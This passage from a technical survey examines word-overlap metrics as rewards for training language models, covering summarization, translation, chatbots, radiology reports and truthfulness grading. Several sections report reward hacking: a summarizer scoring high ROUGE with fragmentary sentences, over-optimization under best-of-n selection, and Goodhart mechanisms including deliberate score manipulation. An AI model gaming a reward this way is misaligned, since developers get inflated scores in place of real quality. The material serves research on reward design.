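(The supervised loss gets such a small weight partly because the two losses differ in scale.) Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
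| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE score got the lowest ratings. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One, about a Formula 1 race, includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. The words "Lewis Hamilton has" also appear in the reference, so the fragment counts toward the score even though it omits what Hamilton did. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it doesn't require the model to finish the sentence. This is an early case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped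 abruptly.

The mixed objective prevented the broken endings because the supervised loss makes such fragments unlikely. It also produced slightly better ratings than supervised training alone, so the overlap reward may have helped when the supervised loss kept the text fluent. The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, but these results come from different models.

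Later systems kept similar safeguards. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) uses a mixed loss in all its reinforcement-learning experiments to keep the summaries readable. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), reinforcement learning trains only the part of the system that selects sentences from the article, and a separate network rewrites them. That second network learned only from supervised training, so optimizing the reward couldn't lead it to write fragments. On 100 articles, raters found this system's summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier supervised system.

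### Did the reward matter at all?

A higher BLEU score after reinforcement learning doesn't prove that the model learned from BLEU. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) refined a German-to-English system with BLEU as the reward, which raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

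Their proposed explanation is that training made the model's distribution "peakier", meaning that it gave more probability to words that were already likely. Suppose the reward is always 1 and the model must choose between two words, the first of which has a probability of 0.9. When the model samples the first word, the update raises that word's logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) by an amount proportional to 0.1. When it samples the other word, the update lowers the first word's logit by an amount proportional to 0.9. These changes cancel on average, since $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.1 \times 0.9$. But training visits each context only a few times, so in most contexts the model samples only the likely word, and the updates make that word even likelier. GRPO avoids this particular effect because equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero.

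Choshen and colleagues also doubted that the reward could correct many mistakes. In their simulations, the best word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. In the real system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the right word ranked fourth or lower about half the time. Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training had similar trouble, and it doesn't exactly maximize the expected reward. In one three-outcome example, that reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles near 0.295.

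Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that the earlier test left the reward little to teach, because the model had already trained on the same kind of data. In their own version of that setup, BLEU as a reward added at most about 0.5 points. They then took a model that had trained on a different domain and adapted it to translating talks:

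| Further training on talks | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, best version with one sample per sentence | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 27.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 29.38 |

The reward clearly mattered here. Subtracting the average reward, much as GRPO does, added almost two BLEU points. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references scored highest, which fits the earlier point that a reference carries more information than a score.

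Together, the two studies suggest that a BLEU reward can teach a model something new when the model has much to learn, but does little when the model has already learned from similar references. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) reports similarly small gains of 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU points in four language pairs. Choshen and colleagues disagree with Kiegeland and Kreutzer about whether the reward raises BLEU. Neither group asked people to judge the translations, so their results don't show whether a higher BLEU score makes translations better.

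### Replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, studied that second question by changing the reward and keeping the summarizer. They started with 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, each rated by five people. ROUGE's correlation with these ratings was about 0.3. Only about 40% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were also rated good by people.

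The researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained a reward model to predict the better summary in each pair. The model's input was the article and the summary, without a reference, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the ratings. The researchers then used either ROUGE-L or the learned reward to train the sentence-selecting system described above. Three people rated the resulting summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

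| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Human rating | Share of articles on which it got the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The learned reward produced better summaries with a lower ROUGE score. That test used only twenty articles, but a second test had a similar result. Five people rated 30 summaries from each of three systems that copy whole sentences from the article. The systems' ROUGE-1 scores were 41.5, 40.0 and 39.6, and their human ratings were 1.66, 2.27 and 2.52, so the human ratings ranked the systems in exactly the opposite order. The system with the highest ROUGE score also wrote the longest summaries and sometimes repeated information, which annoyed raters. Böhm and colleagues suggest that length explains its high score, because longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE scores at these lengths.

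### Training on preferences instead

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made a much larger comparison at OpenAI in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used 123,169 Reddit posts, each with its author's own short summary as the reference. They first trained models of up to 13 billion parameters to predict these references. Paid labelers then made about 65,000 choices between pairs of summaries, and the researchers fitted reward models to those choices. Finally, they trained summarizers with reinforcement learning on the reward model's score, with a KL penalty.

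In an earlier project, labelers had favored summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this time the researchers gave labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a test set, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.

The main test measured how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the human-written reference. They preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The rate was about 70% for a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters. That model's summaries were longer than the references, and adjusting for length lowered the rate to about 65%.

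A model that reproduced the references exactly would score 50%. The preference-trained models scored above 50%, even though their ROUGE scores were slightly lower than those of the supervised models.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often different scorers agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so a scorer couldn't succeed just by recognizing the better model.

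| Scorer | Samples from 1.3B supervised model | Samples from 6.7B supervised model | Samples from 6.7B preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Always choosing the longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |

ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries, and for the 6.7B model it did no better than choosing the longer summary. On summaries from the preference-trained model, it did no better than chance, so a developer who switched to ROUGE at that stage would be training on noise. Labelers also found these summaries harder to compare, and their agreement rate fell by about ten percentage points. But the reward model still agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other.

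The reward model also detected a kind of error that word counts miss. When the researchers swapped people's roles in a summary, as in the earlier example of the police and the gunman, the 6.7B model scored the original higher about 97% of the time.

Poor references may have added to ROUGE's problems on news. Labelers scored the CNN and Daily Mail references 5.54 out of 7 on average, but gave 6.23 to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers checked 20 cases in which labelers strongly preferred the article's opening. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The news sites had written the references as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. Paulus and colleagues and Böhm and colleagues used the same CNN and Daily Mail data, so their ROUGE rewards were higher for summaries that resembled these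 flawed references.

### What best-of-n selection shows

Best-of-n selection tests a score without training the model, so the details of a reinforcement learning algorithm don't affect the result. The model writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to the 1.3B supervised model, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, and asked labelers to compare the selected summaries with the references. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by any of three reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. Past the peak, quality also fell much faster with ROUGE, though selecting too strongly by a reward model eventually lowers quality too.

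A simple model shows how much a weak score can help. Let $S$ be an answer's score and $Q$ its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If they are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

where $Z$ is normal with mean zero and independent of $S$. Selecting by $S$ gives no information about $Z$, so the gain is $\rho$ times that of a perfect judge, as in the earlier formula. The highest of 16 independent normal values averages 1.77. With $\rho = 0.3$, about what Böhm and colleagues found for ROUGE, the gain in quality is

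$$0.3 \times 1.77 \approx 0.53$$

Choosing answers by quality would gain the full 1.77. Even choosing the best of 1,000 answers by score gains only 0.97, which is less than the 1.03 gained by choosing the best of four by quality.

This model predicts that the score rises faster than quality, as in Google's experiment, but it can't explain why quality falls. Average quality at a given score is $\rho S$, which increases linearly with the score. More selection therefore always improves average quality, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

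The prediction changes if a few poor answers get very high scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is just a string of fragments that match the reference. Its score is 5 standard deviations above average, which almost no fluent answer reaches, but its quality is 3 standard deviations below average. The other answers follow the same normal model as before.

| Number of answers $n$ | Choosing by quality, all fluent | Choosing by score, all fluent | Choosing by score, 1 in 1,000 is a pile of fragments |
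|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −1.54 |

A group of 16 answers contains a pile of fragments only 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, the chance rises to 63%, and the pile is then selected because it has the highest score. As the group grows, the quality of the selected answer rises at first and then falls well below average. This is over-optimization, in which the score keeps improving after quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. An ordinary meta-evaluation would hardly reveal the danger, because the correlation between score and quality over all answers would still be about 0.28.

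Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n because each success makes similar answers more common. If one sampled answer in a GRPO group is just a series of fragments, it gets by far the largest advantage, and the next group is more likely to contain another. KL divergence from the starting model roughly indicates the difference. For best-of-n, it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.2 for 512. The final preference-trained summarizers had KL divergences of 14 to 18 from their starting models.

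### Four ways a score and quality can come apart

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of the problem into four mechanisms.

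The normal model above is an example of regressional Goodhart. The score contains some error, and the error usually favors the highest-scoring answer. *Embedded Agency* compares this to choosing basketball players only by height. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person is rarely the best player. The chosen answer is therefore usually worse than its score suggests, but in the normal model, selecting for higher scores still doesn't reduce quality.

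Extremal Goodhart occurs when strong selection for a score produces outputs outside the range in which score and quality were correlated. Among fluent summaries, one that shares more words with the reference probably covers more of the story. That correlation does not hold for text made of fragments, which is why the Formula 1 summary could score so well.

In causal Goodhart, the score uses a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. This may have contributed to the overlong summaries that Paulus and colleagues got from ROUGE-2, along with the metric's tendency to reward additional words.

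In the fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the models of its time as too weak for such strategies. The ROUGE results can also be explained without them, since repeated updates can reinforce a fragment whether or not the model represents how the metric works.

Selecting for a high score can also fail when the score's errors are sometimes extremely large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the score as the true goal plus an error. If both are normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, huge errors are much more common than huge differences in quality, and the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa,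 Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, some models get an arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

These theorems don't directly explain the ROUGE results. BLEU and ROUGE can't exceed 1, so their errors can't be arbitrarily large. If an error is independent of quality, choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because better quality always raises an answer's chance of selection. Paulus and colleagues' model fell below its starting point on both readability and relevance, so the errors must have favored bad answers, as they do when fragments get credit for matching words.

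A KL penalty or a mixed loss helps prevent such fragments because the starting model assigns them low probability, but it protects much less against fluent mistakes. "Do take these two medicines together" is an ordinary English sentence, so training can make it more likely without moving the model far from its starting point.

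## Why has word overlap worked as a reward in some recent training?

In 2025, Chang and colleagues trained chatbots with BLEU as the reward, and these scored about as well as models they had trained with a reward model. They used ordinary smoothed BLEU, usually with a single reference per prompt, so the metric had not improved since the older failures. The models, references and tasks were all different from those in the earlier studies.

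### Agreement with users' choices

Before training, they checked whether BLEU gives higher scores to the answers that people prefer. They sampled 900 comparisons without ties from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and choose the better answer. Nine language models then wrote references for these prompts. They kept only the 889 prompts that all nine models answered, which removed some requests that a model might have been right to refuse.

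| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 75.6% or 77.6% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |

The conference version of the paper still gives two figures for the largest reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the analysis. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU with five references came close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

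One reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o was enough for over 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also strong, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude. Most word sequences in such a long reference match neither answer, which makes the answers harder to tell apart.

Format explains some of the agreement. In one example, a user asked whether some financial advice was fraudulent and wanted the reply as a JSON object, a structured data format. Both answers correctly called the advice fraudulent, but only one used JSON, and it scored 8.7 out of 100 on BLEU while the other scored 2.7. BLEU did poorly on math and reasoning, probably because equivalent results such as "1/2" and "0.5" can share no words.

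The 74% figure probably overstates how well BLEU ranks answers during training. The two answers in an Arena comparison come from different models, and one model may be much better than the other, whereas all the answers in a GRPO group come from the same model. When both answers came from the same model, ROUGE agreed with Stiennon and colleagues' labelers only about 57% of the time.

### Training with BLEU as the reward

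The training prompts came from the pool of 50,000 described earlier, most of which involve some kind of writing. Chang and colleagues had each starting model answer every prompt and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores. GRPO then went through these prompts once, sampling eight answers to each, for a total of 40,000 answers and 1,250 updates.

The experiments started from three models. Two were Qwen2.5 models without their developer's instruction training. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, was too weak at answering requests, so it first went through supervised fine-tuning on the whole pool. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of challenging user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

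| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own instruction-trained model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

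With BLEU as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.3 points lower than it did with the reward model, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 2.4 points lower. Llama scored slightly higher with BLEU. Nearly all of the gap on Qwen2.5-7B came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

Choshen and colleagues found that in translation, a constant reward raised BLEU as much as a real one did. Training with random rewards tests whether the same problem arises here. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the models did learn something from the BLEU scores.

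BLEU is also cheap to compute. A fast implementation scores an answer in 0.0008 seconds, while the 8B reward model takes 0.0393 seconds.

### Were the answers better?

An LLM judge may favor some of the same features that BLEU rewards, such as familiar formatting, so human ratings are a useful check. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They hadn't helped set up the comparison or seen the answers before, and they didn't know which model had written which.

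One rater judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the raters preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in 32.5% and 47.5% of pairs, respectively. They often disagreed. On the 63 pairs where both picked a winner, their Cohen's kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The test gives no sign that training on BLEU produced much worse answers, but it is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

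BLEU did better than expected on factual accuracy, which Chang and colleagues measured with VeriScore. This program extracts the factual claims from an answer and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
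| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model. One possible reason is that a correct name or date matches the reference, while an invented one usually doesn't.

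But VeriScore doesn't check whether the claims answer the question. Asked about the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka. This was wrong because Tanaka was no longer alive in October 2023. VeriScore rejected the claim that she was, but still marked at least 13 of the answer's 19 claims as supported, including that she had lived through both world wars.

The experiments provide little evidence about safety. The researchers counted stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which appeared in 2.3% of answers from the Qwen2.5-7B model trained with BLEU and 4.3% of answers from the version trained with a reward model. They didn't check whether the refusals were appropriate, so the lower rate could reflect fewer needless refusals or more help with harmful requests. They also didn't test whether the model remains honest when a user pushes for a false answer.

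### Large differences between answers

The untrained Qwen model sometimes gave answers unrelated to the request. When asked for four headlines about renewable energy, it wrote about counting fruit in a Python table and added some Korean text. Even a crude measure like word overlap can be used to distinguish such an answer from a relevant one.

Suppose four of the eight answers in a GRPO group are irrelevant and have BLEU scores of 0.02, while the other four are relevant and score 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.057, so the relevant answers all get positive advantages, from 0.44 to 1.49, and the irrelevant ones get −0.96. The update favors the relevant answers even if BLEU ranks them in the wrong order.

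Once the model stops giving irrelevant answers, a group might contain two answers at each of the four higher scores. The mean is 0.13 and the standard deviation only 0.022, so the advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34. The answers that score 0.10 and 0.12 now have negative advantages, although they may differ from the others only in wording. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in overlap can have as much influence late in training as large differences did early on.

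The effect of prompt choice fits this account. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000 prompts that differed in how closely the starting model's answers already matched the references. The benchmark average reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with a random selection and 38.8 with medium ones. With the easiest prompts it was 33.4, slightly below the starting model's 34.3. Results with the reward model depended less on prompt choice, at least for the Qwen models.

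Training on the 1,000 hardest prompts also gave a slightly better result than training on the full 5,000, which averaged 44.6. Using the full set meant both easier prompts and more training, so we can't tell which made the difference. The researchers didn't continue training for much longer to see whether quality would eventually fall, as it did in the best-of-n tests with ROUGE.

Even this short training strengthened a habit that the models didn't get from the references. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3B model began 51.6% that way, though fewer than 1% of the references contain the phrase. The models trained with a reward model often began with "Sure!" instead. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a slight tendency in the starting models. One extra word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward did little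 to discourage it.

Large differences between answers may also explain the results of RefAlign, which uses BERTScore as its reward. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports that the preferred and rejected answers in a well-known preference dataset have an average BERTScore similarity of only 0.054, on a scale where two unrelated sentences typically score about 0. When two answers differ that much, the better one may be easy to identify by its similarity to a good reference.

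To test this, they collected 600 prompts and had a model write three answers to each. They added a fourth answer that was either meaningless or one that people had rejected. BERTScore and a reward model each picked the best of the four, and GPT-4o compared their picks. With answers from Mistral 7B, BERTScore's pick won 20.2% of the time, the reward model's won 26.3%, and the rest were ties, so BERTScore did at least as well as the reward model on 73.7% of prompts. The bad fourth answer made the task easier for both.

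RefAlign's reward for an answer $y$ is BERTScore recall, $R$, with a small adjustment for length:

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{C+|y|}\right)R$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $C$ is a constant. Recall doesn't penalize extra text, so the adjustment gives shorter answers a slight advantage. If $C$ were 100, the adjustment would multiply recall by 1.005 for a 100-token answer and by 1.002 for a 400-token one.

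Zhao and colleagues report that RefAlign performs about as well as earlier alignment methods in various settings. But they cite earlier work in which METEOR, an overlap metric that recognizes word stems and synonyms, failed as a reinforcement-learning reward for summarization. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, ROUGE and BERTScore did worse than a reward model when training started from the same fine-tuned model.

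### References that fit the model

A model can learn only a limited amount from references no better than its own answers, so references from stronger writers should help. Chang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hard prompts with references from different sources.

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, written by people and models | 45.3 |
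| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

References from every source except Gemini improved the model substantially, but the strength of the reference writer doesn't explain which references worked best. Those from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, did slightly better than those from the much larger DeepSeek-V3, while references from Gemini, one of the strongest models in the group, brought almost no improvement.

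Length is a likely cause of Gemini's poor result. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but the training setup stopped every answer at 512. Against a reference of average length, even an answer at that limit would have a brevity penalty of about $\exp(1 - 670/512)$, or 0.73, and a 300-token answer would have one of 0.29. Training therefore pushed the model to write as much as possible, whether or not the question needed it. The original references had at most 512 tokens, so they didn't cause this problem. The set of five sources included Gemini's references and still worked well, perhaps because BLEU uses the reference whose length is closest to the answer's.

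Agreement with users predicted training results only roughly. Across the five single-model sources, its correlation with the benchmark average was 0.34, but five points are too few to conclude much from that. Combining BLEU with the reward model gave higher agreement with users than either alone, but training on the combination gave a benchmark average of 43.9, below the 45.3 from BLEU alone.

### Learning from references without a metric

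BLEU beat one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen models, but a pass of GRPO involves eight times as many training examples, because the model writes eight answers per prompt. When Chang and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning the same number of steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and almost tied on Llama. On these benchmarks, training on the references was enough to produce the improvement, even without the model learning from its own answers as it does in reinforcement learning.

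(They consider no comparison of the two methods strictly fair, since one repeats the same references and the other scores new answers. The supervised model in the factuality test may also have had only the single pass, which would put it at a disadvantage.)

Learning from sampled answers looked more useful in an IBM study of speech models. In *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025) trained models that take spoken input and produce text. The tasks were answering questions about audiobook passages and translating spoken English into written German. They tuned the settings of both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then compared the best version of each.

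On translation, supervised fine-tuning lowered the larger model's BLEU score from 32.48 to 31.62, while GRPO with BLEU as the reward raised it to 35.08. GRPO also scored higher than supervised fine-tuning on question answering with both model sizes. GRPO took much more computing time, but giving supervised fine-tuning a similar budget improved its results little further. The evaluation used only automatic scores that compare answers with the same kind of reference, which favors a model trained on such a score.

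### Gains beyond the rewarded metric

Elmakies and colleagues trained the smaller speech model on question answering using several metrics as rewards, to see how much the choice of reward matters. A metric not used in the reward gives a somewhat more independent measure of improvement.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.74 | 56.66 | 53.01 | 91.17 |
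| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.88 | 65.13 | 64.64 | 94.15 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 68.56 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-1 reward | 38.81 | 68.87 | 60.65 | 93.54 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 66.99 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

Each reward produced the highest score on its own metric. Every reward also improved all four scores over the untrained model, so the model learned something general about the task. But compared with supervised fine-tuning, only the BLEU reward improved all four scores. The ROUGE-1 reward raised ROUGE-1 and lowered the other three, which a developer who trained and tested on ROUGE-1 alone would have missed.

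Training also needed a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, training became unstable, especially on larger datasets. A strong penalty reduced the reward the model could reach, so the researchers chose a small one.

Medical reports raise the question of whether a higher score means more accurate content. Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, trained models that describe chest X-rays. Radiologists can list their findings in any order, so a metric based on long word sequences may penalize a correct report for its arrangement. The researchers therefore split each report into sentences and compared the sentences' embeddings without regard to order. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between generated sentence $i$ and reference sentence $j$, then the "Chamfer" distance between reports of $n$ and $m$ sentences is

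$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j d_{ij} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i d_{ij}\right)$$

and the reward is $1 - D$. This resembles BERTScore with whole sentences in place of tokens. An alternative, the "Hausdorff" distance, uses the single worst match instead of the averages.

For example, suppose a generated report has two sentences, each 0.05 from its match in a three-sentence reference. The report omits the third finding, whose nearest generated sentence is 0.40 away. The Chamfer distance is about 0.11, which gives a reward of 0.89. The Hausdorff distance is 0.40, which gives a reward of 0.60, so it penalizes the missing finding much more.

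The researchers started with supervised fine-tuning and then applied GRPO to three models on two datasets. Chamfer gave the best average results on one dataset and Hausdorff on the other, and both improved on supervised fine-tuning. Two of the measures were specific to radiology. RadGraph F1 compares the clinical findings in two reports and how those findings relate to each other, and CheXbert F1 compares the conditions that a program detects in each report.

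Some losses don't show in the averages. For the smallest model on one dataset, the Chamfer reward raised BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367 but lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224. The reports' embeddings became more similar to those of the references, but the reports matched fewer of the references' clinical details.

Gulluk and colleagues also used the distances without any training. They had general-purpose models write several reports for each X-ray and kept the one closest to the training reports. With one prompt and the best selection rule, this raised GPT-4o mini's BERTScore from 0.206 to 0.245 and its CheXbert F1 from 0.695 to 0.716. The training reports came from other X-rays, so a report can score higher just by being more typical. Typical reports are often right because many X-rays show similar things, but a rare finding that a doctor needs to know about makes a report less typical.

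## Which honest and safe answers does a reference score miss or penalize?

Honest answers can lose points for being unusual, as can X-ray reports that mention a rare finding. An answer that corrects a popular myth or admits that the model doesn't know may differ greatly from the reference, while a confident falsehood can closely resemble it.

### Correcting a misconception

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Models that learn to predict human text also learn the false beliefs in it. In one family of models, the smallest gave true answers 44% of the time and the largest 27%.

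Every question comes with several true references, $T$, and several false ones, $F$. One way to grade an answer $a$ automatically is to compare it with the closest of each:

$$\text{score}(a) = \max_{t \in T} s(a,t) - \max_{f \in F} s(a,f)$$

An answer with a positive score counts as true. Lin and colleagues used ROUGE-1 and the learned metric BLEURT for the similarity $s$, and BLEU can also be used.

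Subtracting an answer's similarity to false references cancels out wording that true and false answers share. Suppose the true reference is "coughing cannot help stop a heart attack" and a model answers "coughing can help stop a heart attack". This dangerous answer scores 0.86 on ROUGE-1 F1 and 0.64 on BLEU against the true reference alone. If the false references include the same sentence, the scores drop to −0.14 and −0.36.

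This works only if the true references include similar wording. One true reference in the benchmark is "No, 'cough CPR' is ineffective for heart attacks." If that were the only one, the correct answer "coughing cannot help stop a heart attack" would share only one word with it and six of seven words with the myth. Its score would be 0.13 − 0.86, or about −0.72. People often deny a myth by repeating it with a "not", and honest answers of this kind are especially likely to fail.

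Lin and colleagues checked how often each method's true-or-false label matched a human label. They also trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3 that labels answers directly, on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 human-labeled model answers.

| Answers from | Calling every answer false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 63.2% | 65.7% | 64.3% | 90.2% |
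| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion parameters | 46.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| A person | 6% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

The similarity scores seem fairly accurate on the largest GPT-3 model, but that model mostly repeats myths that the false references cover. The last row matters more for training because most of its answers are true. ROUGE-1 mislabeled 28% of the person's answers. Only 6% of the answers were false, so at least 22% were true but marked false. A model trained on this score would lose reward for many of the answers the developer wants.

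GPT-judge did much better, but it was trained on all of the benchmark's questions, so it isn't a general judge of truth. It also tended to mark careful, qualified answers as false. One of these was a person's statement that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in Hans Christian Andersen's fictional tale.

Preference training seems to help with misconceptions. InstructGPT, which OpenAI fine-tuned with human preferences, was more truthful on these questions than the original GPT-3. So was WebGPT, though it could also search the web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) cites further evidence that preference training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But the raters have to know the truth, because a rater who believes a myth will choose the answer that repeats it.

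### False labels in hallucination research

Similarity scores also mislabel answers to factual questions. Researchers have built detectors that try to spot hallucinations (fluent but false statements) without looking up the answer, for instance by measuring how uncertain the model was. To test a detector, researchers need labels for which answers are false, and many have taken these from ROUGE-L. They count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3 against the reference.

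Short references make this rule unreliable. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "the capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/6. Its $F_1$ is 0.29, so it is classed as a hallucination. If the reference is "4 March 1961", the wrong answer "4 March 1916" has an $F_1$ of 0.67 and passes.

For *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), three people checked 200 of a Mistral model's answers to real search queries. About 60% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations were correct. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and an LLM judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L's error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

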